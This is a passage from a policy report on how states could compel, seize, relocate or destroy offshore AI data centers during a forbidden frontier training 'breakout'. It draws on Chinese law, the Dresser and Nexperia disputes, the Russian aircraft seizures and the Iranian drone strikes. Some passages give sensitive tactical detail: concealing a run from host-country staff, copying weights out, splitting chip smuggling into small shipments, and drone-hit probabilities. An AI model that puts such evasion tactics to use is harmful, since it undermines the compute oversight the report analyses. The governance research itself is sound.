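| National Intelligence Law | No | Yes, for intelligence work | Partly | Explicit for agencies, implied for companies |
| National Defense Mobilization Law | Indirectly | Doubtful | Yes, at home | Doubtful |
| Data Security Law | As a penalty | Yes | No | Explicit for harm to China, doubtful for handing over data |
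| Export Control Law | Yes, for controlled items | No | No | Explicit |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Partly | No | No | Implied |

**The National Intelligence Law** of 2017 has the broadest wording. Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work. Article 10 allows the intelligence agencies to operate inside and outside China. Article 17 lets their staff requisition or take priority use of vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings.

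An agency could argue that a cluster of accelerators is communications equipment, but this seems strained. The law also covers only intelligence work, so a ministry wanting a model for industry would need a different legal basis. The law applies to ByteDance's Chinese companies and to Chinese citizens on its staff. Whether a Singaporean subsidiary is also an "organization" under Article 7 is unclear, but Beijing could give the order to people in China who control the subsidiary.

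The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 is China's nearest equivalent to the Defense Production Act, and its requisition power is stronger. Once the state has decided to mobilize, governments from the county level up can requisition civilian facilities, equipment and sites if reserves fall short. These include resources that organizations "own or use," which on its face covers rented servers.

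This law is a poor basis for using chips in Malaysia. It assigns requisition to Chinese county and provincial governments, which have no authority there, and it does not mention property abroad. Mobilization also requires a decision by the national legislature's standing committee in response to a threat to the country, which might suit an open confrontation but would expose a secret breakout.

China's 2021 **Data Security Law** requires organizations and individuals to cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. It also makes people outside China liable if their handling of data harms Chinese national security, but this power to punish does not clearly extend to data on a foreign server.

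Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organizations in China to give foreign courts or police any data stored in China without official approval. If an American court demanded data stored in Beijing under the CLOUD Act, a cloud provider could be unable to obey both countries' laws. The prohibition would not cover data stored in Johor, Malaysia.

China's **Export Control Law** of 2020 covers goods, technology and services, including their re-export, and violators outside China can be held liable. Beijing could use it to keep controlled Chinese technology out of a foreign data center. Like its American counterpart, the law does not authorize the government to make anyone operate a machine.

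**The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law** of 2021 is mainly a defense against American orders. Article 12 forbids any organization or individual to carry out discriminatory foreign restrictions against Chinese citizens or companies, and victims can sue in Chinese courts. If Aolani cut off ByteDance on American instructions, ByteDance could sue it in China. A lawsuit would be a serious threat to a cloud company with Chinese assets or other Chinese customers, but a company with neither could probably ignore it. Beijing can also forbid organizations in China to deal with foreign companies it sanctions.

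### Fruehauf: a French court takes over the company

France has twice defeated American attempts to control subsidiaries on its territory. Both disputes were about orders to stop a sale, so they are only indirect evidence about an order to use a data center.

In the mid-1960s the United States embargoed China under the Trading with the Enemy Act. Fruehauf-France, a trailer maker two-thirds owned by an American company, had agreed to supply 60 trailers to the French truck company Berliet, which planned to export them to China. According to Corcoran, the US Treasury apparently contacted the American parent, which ordered its subsidiary to cancel the contract.

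Berliet refused to cancel and threatened to sue. Raoul Massardy, the French president of Fruehauf-France, resigned, and the French minority directors sued the American side in a commercial court. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, Berliet accounted for 40% of Fruehauf-France's exports, canceling could cost the company more than five million francs in damages, and more than 600 French workers would lose their jobs if it collapsed.

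The court appointed a receiver to run the company and complete the contract, and the American parent lost its appeal in 1965. Corcoran found no evidence that the US government tried to prosecute the parent, even though its subsidiary had clearly broken the embargo.

The Treasury's power over the trailers depended entirely on the parent's control of the subsidiary, so France could remove that power by changing who ran the subsidiary. The minority shareholders gave the court a reason to intervene. A wholly owned data center company might have nobody inside with an interest in complaining, which is one reason a host state might insist on local shareholders. Corcoran suggested that Canada require Canadian shareholders, who could act as "watchdogs."

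### Dresser: France requisitions the work

In December 1981, after Poland imposed martial law, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. On June 18, 1982, he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American technology under license. The extended ban covered contracts they had already signed.

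Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Dallas company, was to supply 21 compressors for the pipeline. On August 23 the French government requisitioned its services and ordered it to deliver. French police supervised the loading, and the first three compressors left for the Soviet Union three days after the order.

Two hours after the ship sailed, the Commerce Department asked for an order cutting Dresser France off from American exports, and it obtained the order the same day, according to Appleton. Twelve days later, officials narrowed the order to oil and gas equipment and technology. Perlow cites the commerce secretary's estimate that such orders would cost each of four European companies between $75 million and $600 million in sales over three years, and cost American companies about $600 million.

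Dresser argued in an American court that Washington had no jurisdiction over a French company's exports. The court twice refused to suspend the order, but never decided the jurisdiction question. In a related case, *Sensor*, a Dutch court ruled that the United States could not bind an American-owned company in the Netherlands on grounds of self-protection unless American national security or creditworthiness was at stake. Washington would have a better argument in an AI crisis, where its security might well be at stake.

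Reagan lifted the sanctions on November 13, citing an agreement with European governments on trade with the Soviet bloc. France announced three hours later that it was not a party to the agreement.

France had, in effect, ordered a foreign-owned company to work for the state. It could do so because the factory and its workers were in France, and employees who disobeyed faced civil and criminal penalties. The host government therefore generally has the clearest legal power to make a data center operate. If the United States ordered an American company to switch off a cluster in France, the French government could try to requisition the cluster and keep it running. It could oppose a US order to start a forbidden run simply by prohibiting the run.

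But Dresser France may have wanted the French order. The US government told the court that the company had encouraged the requisition. It also cited testimony that the president of Dresser's compressor group could have told the French subsidiary to disobey France, but instead chose to disregard the American controls. These claims come from one side in a lawsuit, but a cloud company that disliked an order from its home government would have a clear incentive to ask the host state for a contrary one.

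The dispute also moved slowly compared with a breakout. France requisitioned the work 66 days after Reagan extended the ban, nearly twice the length of a 36-day training run.

### The Affiliates Rule and the rare-earth controls

In autumn 2025, the United States claimed new powers over foreign companies based on who owned them, and China did so based on what their products contained.

BIS's Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, extended American trade blacklists to unlisted foreign companies owned 50% or more by listed ones, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Before then, a blacklisted company could often keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. A one-third stake, like the one Inspur holds in the parent of the server maker Aivres, would not have been enough on its own to trigger the rule. The ultimate-parent test in the remote-access rule also relies on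 ownership.

China announced its own controls on October 9. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), they covered foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths, a kind of control the United States had long applied to semiconductors. The Commerce Ministry set the threshold at 0.1% of a product's value and planned to review exports for advanced chipmaking case by case. A Taiwanese or Dutch supplier might then have needed Beijing's permission to export to a country other than China.

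Both claims depend on controlling future supply. BIS can refuse more chips to a company that ignores the Affiliates Rule, and China can refuse more rare earths to a manufacturer that ignores its controls. Neither claim would give a government the power to make a foreign company train a model.

The two governments suspended both measures for a year in November 2025, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. As that year ended, they extended the suspensions to January 10, 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security did so by regulation, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports a short statement from China's Commerce Ministry. Neither measure applies in December 2026, but each government can quickly bring its own back. The matching dates suggest that both governments see these powers largely as bargaining tools.

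Beijing has kept some related controls. Exporters still need licenses for seven other rare earths that China restricted in April 2025, including two used in high-performance magnets. China has suspended its general ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until January 27, 2027, but still forbids sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

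### Getting compliance without a clear legal power

A government can often avoid a fight like the one over Dresser by dealing only with people at home. The US Treasury did this for years with its embargo on China. It warned American shareholders that they could be liable for a Canadian subsidiary's sales, and it made the American owners apply for any exemption. Corcoran doubts that the law supported this, but no court ruled on the question because companies complied, fearing bad publicity and the loss of government contracts.

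The pressure worked even on a company without an American parent. The aluminum producer Alcan was Canadian, though thousands of Americans together held most of its shares. In 1958 it turned down a Chinese order worth a million dollars, apparently to protect its business in the United States.

A host state cannot easily oppose an order it doesn't know about. Canadian politicians seem to have known little about the Treasury's methods until about 1958, more than seven years after the embargo began. France, by contrast, could requisition Dresser's compressors because the US order was public knowledge.

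Data centers are even more open to this kind of control than factories, because engineers can run them from another country. Engineers in Seattle could revoke the local staff's logins at a company site in Norway and start a training run themselves. Norwegian law might forbid this, but the local staff might see only that the cluster was busy, not what it was running. The home government could also threaten the company's executives with prosecution, which would probably worry them more than a fine in Norway.

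An early example comes from the pipeline dispute, when Washington ordered Dresser, the American parent, to restrict French engineers' access to design data on its computer, according to *Electronic Publishing and Information Flows*. France could requisition the factory and its workers, but not a database in the United States.

| Source of practical power | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Executives and headquarters | Strong over American companies, which can sue | Very strong over Chinese companies, which have little hope of winning in court |
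| Staff and passwords | Strong at sites that American companies operate | Strong at Alibaba's foreign sites, weak at Aolani's |
| Software updates and new chips | Strong over almost any cluster of Nvidia chips, but slow to take effect | Weak, except over Chinese-made hardware |

Washington has practical power over more of the world's compute than Beijing does, because American companies own so much of it and supply many of the other owners. But Beijing can probably expect its own companies to obey faster. An American company might delay an order by going to court, as Dresser tried to do, or its employees might reveal the order to the press. ByteDance would find it much harder to refuse the Chinese government openly.

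Beijing has no authority over Aolani's staff, and ByteDance can use only the chips its contract provides. But Beijing could order ByteDance's engineers in China to start a forbidden run on the chips the company already rents, and they could obey with only the usual service from the data center in Malaysia. Legally, this would be an order to a Chinese company about its own work in China. If Malaysia discovered the run, it might still consider it illegal.

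Local staff have more reason to fear the host state than the firm's home state, because they live under the host state's laws and its police can arrest them. If the host state cuts the power to a cluster, engineers in Seattle or Beijing cannot keep it running.

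## Seizing, moving and destroying offshore chips

A host state that can cut the power to a data center can also keep the chips. The owner might try to ship them home first, and an enemy might bomb them. Seizure or bombing could stop a 36-day training run, but moving a cluster of 36,000 B200s would probably take longer than the run. No government is known to have seized a large AI cluster, so the best evidence comes from cases involving aircraft and a maker of car chips.

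### Russia's seizure of leased aircraft

When Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, Russian airlines were flying several hundred aircraft that belonged to foreign leasing companies. The owners ended the leases and demanded the planes back. On March 10, Russia banned the export of aircraft and aircraft equipment. The legal basis was Resolution 311, a government decree, according to EGA Legal's *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims [2025] EWHC 1430*. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Billions up in the air* (2025) cites a Russian minister's statement that the country had transferred almost 800 aircraft by March 22.

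Russia seized the planes quickly because the airlines already had them, along with the crews and hangars, so the government only had to forbid the airlines to return them. Western governments had little left to retaliate with because they had already banned sales of aircraft and spare parts to Russia. Most of the disputed aircraft were still in Russia and carrying passengers in June 2025, according to the London barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025).

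That month, London's High Court decided which insurers had to pay for 147 of the aircraft and 16 separate engines, insured for more than $4.5 billion in total. The owners could claim under their "all risks" cover if the airlines had kept the planes for commercial reasons, but had to claim under their "war risks" cover if the Russian government was responsible. The court found that the export ban had caused the loss, so the war-risks insurers were liable, according to the official summary, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025).

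That finding was expensive for AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, which had claimed for 116 aircraft and 15 engines. Its war-risks cover had a total limit of $1.2 billion, according to the full judgment in *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025). AerCap won just over $1 billion of the roughly $2 billion it had sought (Insurance Journal, 2026).

The insurers are still disputing in court who should pay. 7KBW's *War risks insurers permission to appeal* reports that three of them have permission to appeal, partly on whether the planes were a "total loss". Two of the three, Chubb and Fidelis, also tried to recover about $340 million from other underwriters, but a court dismissed their claims in May 2026 (Corry, 2026, *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London*). Another trial began in October over policies that the Russian airlines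 had taken out, according to Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*.

A host state could seize accelerators in much the same way, by banning their export and telling the data center's staff to keep working. Malaysia would not need a new law to block exports, because it could stop issuing the permits that, according to The Decoder, it has required since July 2025 for moving high-performance American chips onward.

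The owner would probably wait years for compensation. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war and confiscation, so the owner would need special cover. Even that might not be enough, since ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would cost about twice the war-risks limit of the aircraft lessor AerCap. If the owner were a young neocloud that had borrowed to buy the chips, its lenders could lose heavily too.

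### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and household electronics. It is based in the Netherlands but owned by a Chinese company, Wingtech. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister used the Goods Availability Act against Nexperia, the law's first use since 1952. The Dutch government said in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) that Nexperia's chief executive had improperly moved assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. For a year, the company would need official approval to move parts of its business, dismiss executives or make major strategic decisions (Just Auto's *Dutch government lifts controls on Nexperia*), but normal production could continue.

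Members of Nexperia's own board went to court separately. After a hearing on October 7, the court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, appointed a temporary director and put all but one of the company's shares under an administrator. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that the shares still belong to a Wingtech subsidiary, which has lost its voting majority only while the case lasts. A host state could use a similar procedure to take control of a data center company without buying it.

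China retaliated on October 4, four days after the minister's order, by blocking exports of Nexperia's finished products. The block disrupted carmakers' supplies because about 70% of the company's shipments came from its plant in Dongguan, in southern China. The Netherlands suspended its order on November 19, after China had begun to allow chip exports again, but the court's measures stayed in force.

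By then Nexperia was splitting in two. Its Chinese plants could not get wafers (the silicon discs chips are cut from) from its European factories, and its Dutch headquarters could not use the Chinese plants. Replacing the wafers, a single input, took the Chinese unit most of a year. The unit started looking for other wafers in late 2025 and reached trial production with Chinese suppliers in July and August 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

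Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants (Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*), and Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, from Nexperia and others (Zhang (2026), in *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*). In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million, according to Wingtech. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China (Evertiq (2026), in *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*).

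The Dutch got control of a headquarters but not of the plant that finished most of the chips. A data center is easier to seize usefully because, once the machines are installed, one site can do all the computing with electricity, cooling and a few skilled people. The Dutch case is more useful as a lesson about retaliation. Within days, China hurt carmakers in neighboring countries without touching anything on Dutch soil. A host that seized a Chinese company's chips should expect something similar in whichever industry's loss would hurt it most.

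### Running seized accelerators without the supplier

A host could probably run seized accelerators for at least a year without Nvidia's help, although it would lose some of them along the way. The share still working after a given time is roughly:

share working = e^(−failures per chip per year × years)

The earlier assumption of one failure per chip per year is pessimistic if every failure is counted as permanent, because technicians can fix many faults by restarting a server, reconnecting a cable or taking a part from another machine. The second column below assumes that only one chip in ten is lost for good each year.

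| Time since the seizure | Still working at 1 loss per chip per year | Still working at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 36 days | 91% | 99% |
| 6 months | 61% | 95% |
| 1 year | 37% | 90% |
| 2 years | 14% | 82% |

Even at the higher rate, 36,000 B200s would do about 63% of a full year's work in the first year, enough for six training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. The total could be lower, because 72 chips share the switches and cooling in one rack, and a coolant leak can stop many of them at once. Russia's airlines had the harder job of keeping planes safe to fly for more than three years without the manufacturers' support.

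Software probably wouldn't keep a host from using seized servers for long. The drivers on the servers would keep working without updates, and the tools for training models are mostly free to download. If the owner's engineers had changed the passwords, the host's engineers could usually erase the disks and reinstall the software, which might take a few weeks with testing, but they would lose any encrypted data and weights. Today's clusters generally don't have chips that stop working unless someone renews their authorization. A future compute cap might require such chips, which could become useless to the host within weeks.

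Most hosts lack a use for the machines. To train a frontier model, a host needs a recipe, prepared data and people who have done it before. The UAE might find these people at G42 or hire them, but Malaysia would struggle to do either.

The host could act more quickly by requisitioning the cluster, as France did with Dresser's compressors, and letting the existing user continue. Nobody would have to erase or restart anything, and the chips would easily last until the end of the run. If Washington had just pressed Aolani to drop ByteDance, this kind of seizure would help a breakout instead of stopping it, although Malaysia might be reluctant to defy Washington so openly.

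### How long it would take to move 36,000 B200s home

An owner that feared seizure might try to bring its chips home. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s would fill about 500 racks, with 72 chips in each. One such rack weighs about 1.36 tonnes, so the racks alone weigh:

500 × 1.36 tonnes = 680 tonnes

A large cargo plane such as the Boeing 777F carries about 100 tonnes. The racks would need seven flights, or eight or nine with crates and packing material. Two or three planes could move them all from Malaysia to southern China in a couple of days, or to the United States in about a week.

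The work at both ends takes much longer. Before a rack leaves, technicians have to drain its coolant, disconnect it from power and the network, and pack it so that its internal connections survive the trip. At the destination they reverse these steps, and every cable has to go back in the right place. Then they test the cluster and replace whatever broke on the way.

| Step | Faster case | Slower case |
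|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting and packing | 10 days (50 racks a day) | 25 days (20 a day) |
| Permits, trucks and flights | 4 days | 21 days |
| Installing and connecting | 20 days (25 racks a day) | 50 days (10 a day) |
| Testing | 7 days | 28 days |
| **Total** | **41 days** | **124 days** |

The daily rates are guesses. The faster case is ambitious but not absurd, since xAI reportedly began training at Colossus 1 in 2024 19 days after the first rack arrived. If crews started installing the first racks while others were still packing the last ones, a very well-organized move might take a month.

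All of these times assume an empty building that is ready for this equipment, and such a building is hard to find. Each rack draws about 120 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as an ordinary server rack, and needs liquid cooling. The whole cluster needs between 70 and 120 megawatts, including cooling. If the owner still had to get a grid connection or install cooling pipes, the chips could sit in their crates for months or years. At home, American companies would face the same power shortage that partly led them to put chips abroad.

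Moving the chips also interrupts their use. In the 41 days of the faster case, the cluster could have finished a 10^26 FLOP run in place. A firm planning a breakout would do better to leave the chips where they are and copy the weights home, unless it expected to lose the cluster almost immediately.

An American company could at least bring its chips home lawfully, since American export controls do not restrict shipments into the United States and a company like Microsoft owns the chips it runs abroad. But it would need the host's permission to take them out, and asking might prompt the host to refuse. Russia banned aircraft exports two weeks after invading Ukraine. If a host acted as quickly, an American owner moving chips at the speeds in the table would have few racks, if any, running again by then.

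Chinese firms have a worse starting position. Those that rent chips have no right to move them. Taking Blackwells to China without an American license is illegal whoever owns them, but it apparently happens. The Information says DeepSeek used thousands of smuggled Blackwells, which came from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to The Decoder. If DeepSeek had 3,000 of them, they would have filled 42 racks weighing 57 tonnes in total, little more than half a planeload.

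Smugglers can hide chips among ordinary shipments, especially if they split up the cargo. The shipments C4ADS traced held about nine chips each on average, so moving 36,000 chips that way would take 4,000 shipments. Moving them quickly, in 500 racks, would require chartered planes and dozens of trucks, and the data center would go offline. Nvidia and American officials would be looking for exactly this and would notice the theft, though it might still succeed if nobody reacted in time.

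### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, the day after the American and Israeli war on Iran began, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure and says it is highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose.

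The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to Amazon's equipment, and in some places water used to fight the fires did further damage. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. In April a second strike damaged Amazon's operation in Bahrain, and shrapnel from an interception hit an Oracle building in Dubai (Atalan, *The Gulf’s AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*). Iran's Revolutionary Guard also threatened Stargate UAE.

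Six months later, Amazon had still not repaired everything. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that on September 15 Amazon told customers it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones. A zone is a group of data centers that Amazon keeps separate from other zones so that one accident cannot disable them all. In Bahrain, several zones were damaged, beyond what Amazon had designed its services to survive, and the whole region was effectively offline, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Amazon was replacing the equipment and promised an update "in the coming months."

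Most customers had recovered by then, because they had backups or could copy data that was still accessible. A laboratory that kept its checkpoints in another country would likewise still have them after a bombing.

Data centers are easy to disable because much of their essential equipment stands outside. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers can take a site fully offline. The sites' fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders on the ground.

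Air defenses helped, but not enough to protect one particular building. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, gives figures up to May 6. Iran launched 5,208 drones, of which 253 hit something, and 2,201 ballistic missiles, of which 150 did. About 5% of the drones got through. If an attacker sends *n* drones at one site, and each has the same independent chance, the probability of at least one hit is:

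1 − 0.95^*n*

Fourteen drones would give the attacker an even chance of at least one hit, and about 60 would raise that chance to 95%. One hit might not disable a large campus, and defenders could concentrate their weapons around it. But Iran launched thousands of drones in just over two months, so 60 is not many. Chinese or American missiles would be much harder to stop than drones.

### Whether the Gulf is now too exposed

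Atalan expects the strikes to cause delay and diversification rather than a retreat from the Gulf, though one could conclude from them that the region has become too dangerous for large AI sites. He points to slower construction, more expensive insurance and customers who moved work elsewhere. Indian data centers received inquiries for up to 500 megawatts within a couple of weeks. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, the UAE is considering underground data centers, which suggests that its government takes the danger seriously.

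Soliman argued in May that Iran's attack had failed to frighten investors away. In his view, the Gulf still had money, cheap energy and a good location for serving South Asia and East Africa. The Canadian investor Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership in Qatar would go ahead. Soliman acknowledged that some American companies were waiting to see how the war ended. Part of his evidence comes from Gulf officials, who had an interest in sounding confident.

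Events since then mostly support Soliman on investment, as G42 has finished its first two buildings in Abu Dhabi. But officials plan to spread the later phases over several sites, which makes commercial sense because a cloud company can serve customers from another region while it repairs a damaged one.

If a bomb stops the only cluster that can carry out a forbidden training run, the run is over or at least badly delayed, whatever investors think of the region in the long term. Spreading the chips over several sites would protect some of them but make it harder to train one model on all of them. For a breakout, Atalan's concern about exposure therefore matters more than Soliman's confidence about investment.

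### Which of the three could change the outcome

Of the three, seizure is the most likely to change the outcome of a breakout lasting weeks. The host's police are already in the country and could take over a building in a day if their government decided to. If they did so on day 12 of a 36-day run, the laboratory would have completed only a third of its training. The same police could instead keep the run going after its owner or Washington had tried to end it. The host's choice to stop or continue the run therefore matters more than the legal form of the seizure.

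Destroying the chips could be just as fast, but it would be harder to undo and would mean attacking a third country. When Iran fired at data centers in the Gulf, it was already at war and was firing at many other targets there. It would be an enormous step for the United States to bomb a data center in Malaysia, or for China to bomb one in the UAE, to stop a training run. The attacker would have to be very sure what the chips were doing, and RUSI notes that armies cannot reliably tell whether their enemy is using a commercial data center. If a data center had both military and civilian uses, the laws of war would also require the military gain from hitting it to outweigh the harm to civilians.

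I expect a government would consider sabotage or a cyberattack first. An owner that expected a seizure could also wreck its own machines. A few people with tools could do that much faster than they could pack 500 racks.

Moving the chips would take too long for a breakout lasting weeks, and is not much more practical for one lasting months. A set of 120,000 B200s would fill about 1,670 racks, and installing them at 10 to 25 racks a day would take 67 to 167 days. A 10^27 FLOP run on the same chips takes 107 days. More crews could speed up installation if the building and the power were ready. The move would make more sense in the year before a breakout, when the owner could present it as ordinary business and nobody yet had a reason to stop the planes.

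## How host countries choose sides: Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia

The host government decides whether to seize a data center or order it to keep running, and the main hosts in Southeast Asia would rather do business with both Washington and Beijing than choose between them. But in November 2026, Malaysia moved toward Washington's position on AI chips within two weeks, even though about half of its data center capacity serves the Chinese market. Singapore and Indonesia have also helped American investigators. All three might therefore stop a Chinese training run if Washington pressed them, but they would have much more to lose by stopping an American one. None of them is known to have faced either demand.

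### Johor's data centers and their customers

Data centers multiplied in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, after Singapore stopped approving new ones from 2019 to 2022 because it was short of land and power. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that data centers grew from 0.4% of the investment Malaysia approved in 2021 (RM1.25 billion) to 43.9% in the first half of 2026 (RM95.8 billion).

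*'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that approvals, including cloud computing, had reached RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) by the end of September. If this total and the earlier figure count the same kinds of project, approvals fell from an average of RM48 billion a quarter to RM28 billion in the third quarter, before the American restrictions.

Most of this capacity does not exist yet. Malaysia has approved 117 data centers, but only 55 were operating in November, according to *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (Tan, 2026). Teoh puts current capacity at 1.4 GW. Developers have secured electricity for 12.3 GW, and all 117 projects could draw up to 23.5 GW, more than Peninsular Malaysia's 2024 peak demand of roughly 20 GW. The 23.5 GW figure is probably inflated. A former project manager told Mustaffa that operators may reserve more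 electricity than they need in order to lock in the price.

The figure for how much of the 1.4 GW serves the Chinese market, half, is an industry estimate, because Malaysian law does not require data centers to disclose their users. If that half were used entirely for AI chips, it would power about 470,000 H100 equivalents, nearly half of ChinaTalk's median estimate for all the compute Chinese firms rent abroad. The true number is lower, since many of these data centers host ordinary social media and shopping services.

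American companies are more prominent in new construction. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, told Tan that the builders they follow work mainly for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Across the economy, American investors accounted for about RM60 billion of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, compared with RM38 billion each for China and Singapore. Some of the Singaporean money may come from Chinese or American companies with offices there.

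### Permits for chips leaving Malaysia

Since July 14, 2025, exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or shipping them through the country, has required a permit. The trade ministry, MITI, based this rule on a catch-all clause of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, according to its *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025). The clause requires companies to give at least 30 days' notice before shipping an unlisted item that they have reason to suspect will be misused.

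MITI presented the permit as a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to its permanent control list. Global Trade Alert (2025), which tracks trade measures, lists no end date for the permit, and Teoh describes it as still in force in November 2026. The ministry also advised companies to meet their international obligations "to avoid any secondary sanctions on their businesses," so it evidently wanted to protect Malaysian firms from US sanctions as well as stop smuggling.

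Malaysia's permit makes it harder to move chips but does not affect how companies use them. An owner who wanted to ship a cluster home would have to give notice almost as long as a 36-day training run. A Chinese laboratory that rented the same cluster and copied the model weights back to China would not need a permit. Malaysia also does not require a license to import AI chips.

### The export-control terms of the 2025 trade agreement

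In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that went much further on paper. Article 5.2, in the official text on MITI's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)* page, commits Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States." Malaysia also agreed to ensure that its companies did not "backfill" the controls by supplying what American companies could not, and to cooperate in restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on the American Entity List.

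In return, Washington "may" take this cooperation into account when it administers its export controls. The article did not guarantee Malaysia any chips. Another article let Washington end the agreement if Malaysia signed a new trade deal with a country that threatened essential American interests, presumably China.

The Malaysian government described these duties as much lighter than the text suggests. MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) says that Article 5.2 "merely" provides for cooperation on sensitive goods and that Malaysian law would govern how it worked in practice. The article's reference to Malaysia's "domestic regulatory process" gives this reading some support, but "align with all" is hard to reconcile with the freedom to decide case by case. It is unclear whether "in force" would have covered controls that Washington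 adopted later, such as the remote-access rule.

The two governments never tested the terms. Malaysia had not ratified the agreement when the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind it in February 2026, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*. In March, the new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, called the agreement "null and void", The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026) reports. But RANE's *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026) describes its legal status as unclear because neither side had sent a formal notice of termination.

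Malaysia has since tried to keep its tariff rate at 19%. When Washington proposed new tariffs in November, Johari objected that it had promised Malaysia that rate, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). Malaysia has until the first quarter of 2027 to contest the proposed tariffs. An existing 10% tariff over forced labor and a proposed 18% tariff over excess production capacity could bring the total to 28%, according to The Star's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%* (2026).

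### Malaysia's two weeks in November

Malaysia's position changed quickly after the Megaspeed scandal broke. On November 10, Johari said Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority." Two days later he said he could not see what law he would use to investigate companies that bought chips for their own data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

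On November 13, MITI denied that it had cleared anyone and said it was checking customs records for chips that had left the country. By November 18, two days after Washington announced the remote-access rule, Johari was telling data centers to comply with it. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), a Reuters story, says Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix by then. On November 24, the government advised operators to shut out the seven newly blacklisted companies.

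No trade agreement in force required Malaysia to do this, yet its advice closely matched what Article 5.2 would have required. Fear for the industry better explains the advice. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stopped by November 13, three days before the rule was announced. One of them said that "no lender will touch you" once the United States opens an investigation. YTL Power, part of a Malaysian conglomerate that had Speedmatrix as a tenant, lost an eighth of its market value that week.

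Malaysia questioned Washington's demands. Johari asked Washington to explain how the rule applied to data centers that serve third parties, and he wanted to see shipping records before accusing anyone of re-exporting chips. MITI also corrected the American blacklist, which had placed one of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiaries in Malaysia, according to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*.

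Johari is considering a law that would require companies planning a data center to disclose its operator, its location and the number of chips they import. This would supply most of the register that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues calls for. He did not mention disclosing the data center's customers, so inspectors might be unable to identify a tenant like ByteDance.

### Singapore and Indonesia

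Singapore has few of the region's big new data centers but is the legal home of many companies that use or own them, including Aolani, Megaspeed and ByteDance's subsidiary Spring. It can therefore question executives, search offices and obtain bank records even when the chips are in another country.

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case of suspected chip diversion, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the machines. The servers, which probably contained Nvidia chips, had gone on to Malaysia. Singapore could bring the case without enforcing American export law because deceiving a supplier is a crime in Singapore whatever the goods are. The same approach would not work against a tenant whose supplier knew its identity.

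Singapore's main complaint is that the United States has shared too little evidence. On November 12, 2026, its authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in the 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies, according to Teoh. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, likewise said he had received no formal request from either country. If the United States wanted a host to stop a training run within days, it would have to share intelligence much sooner than it apparently did in this case.

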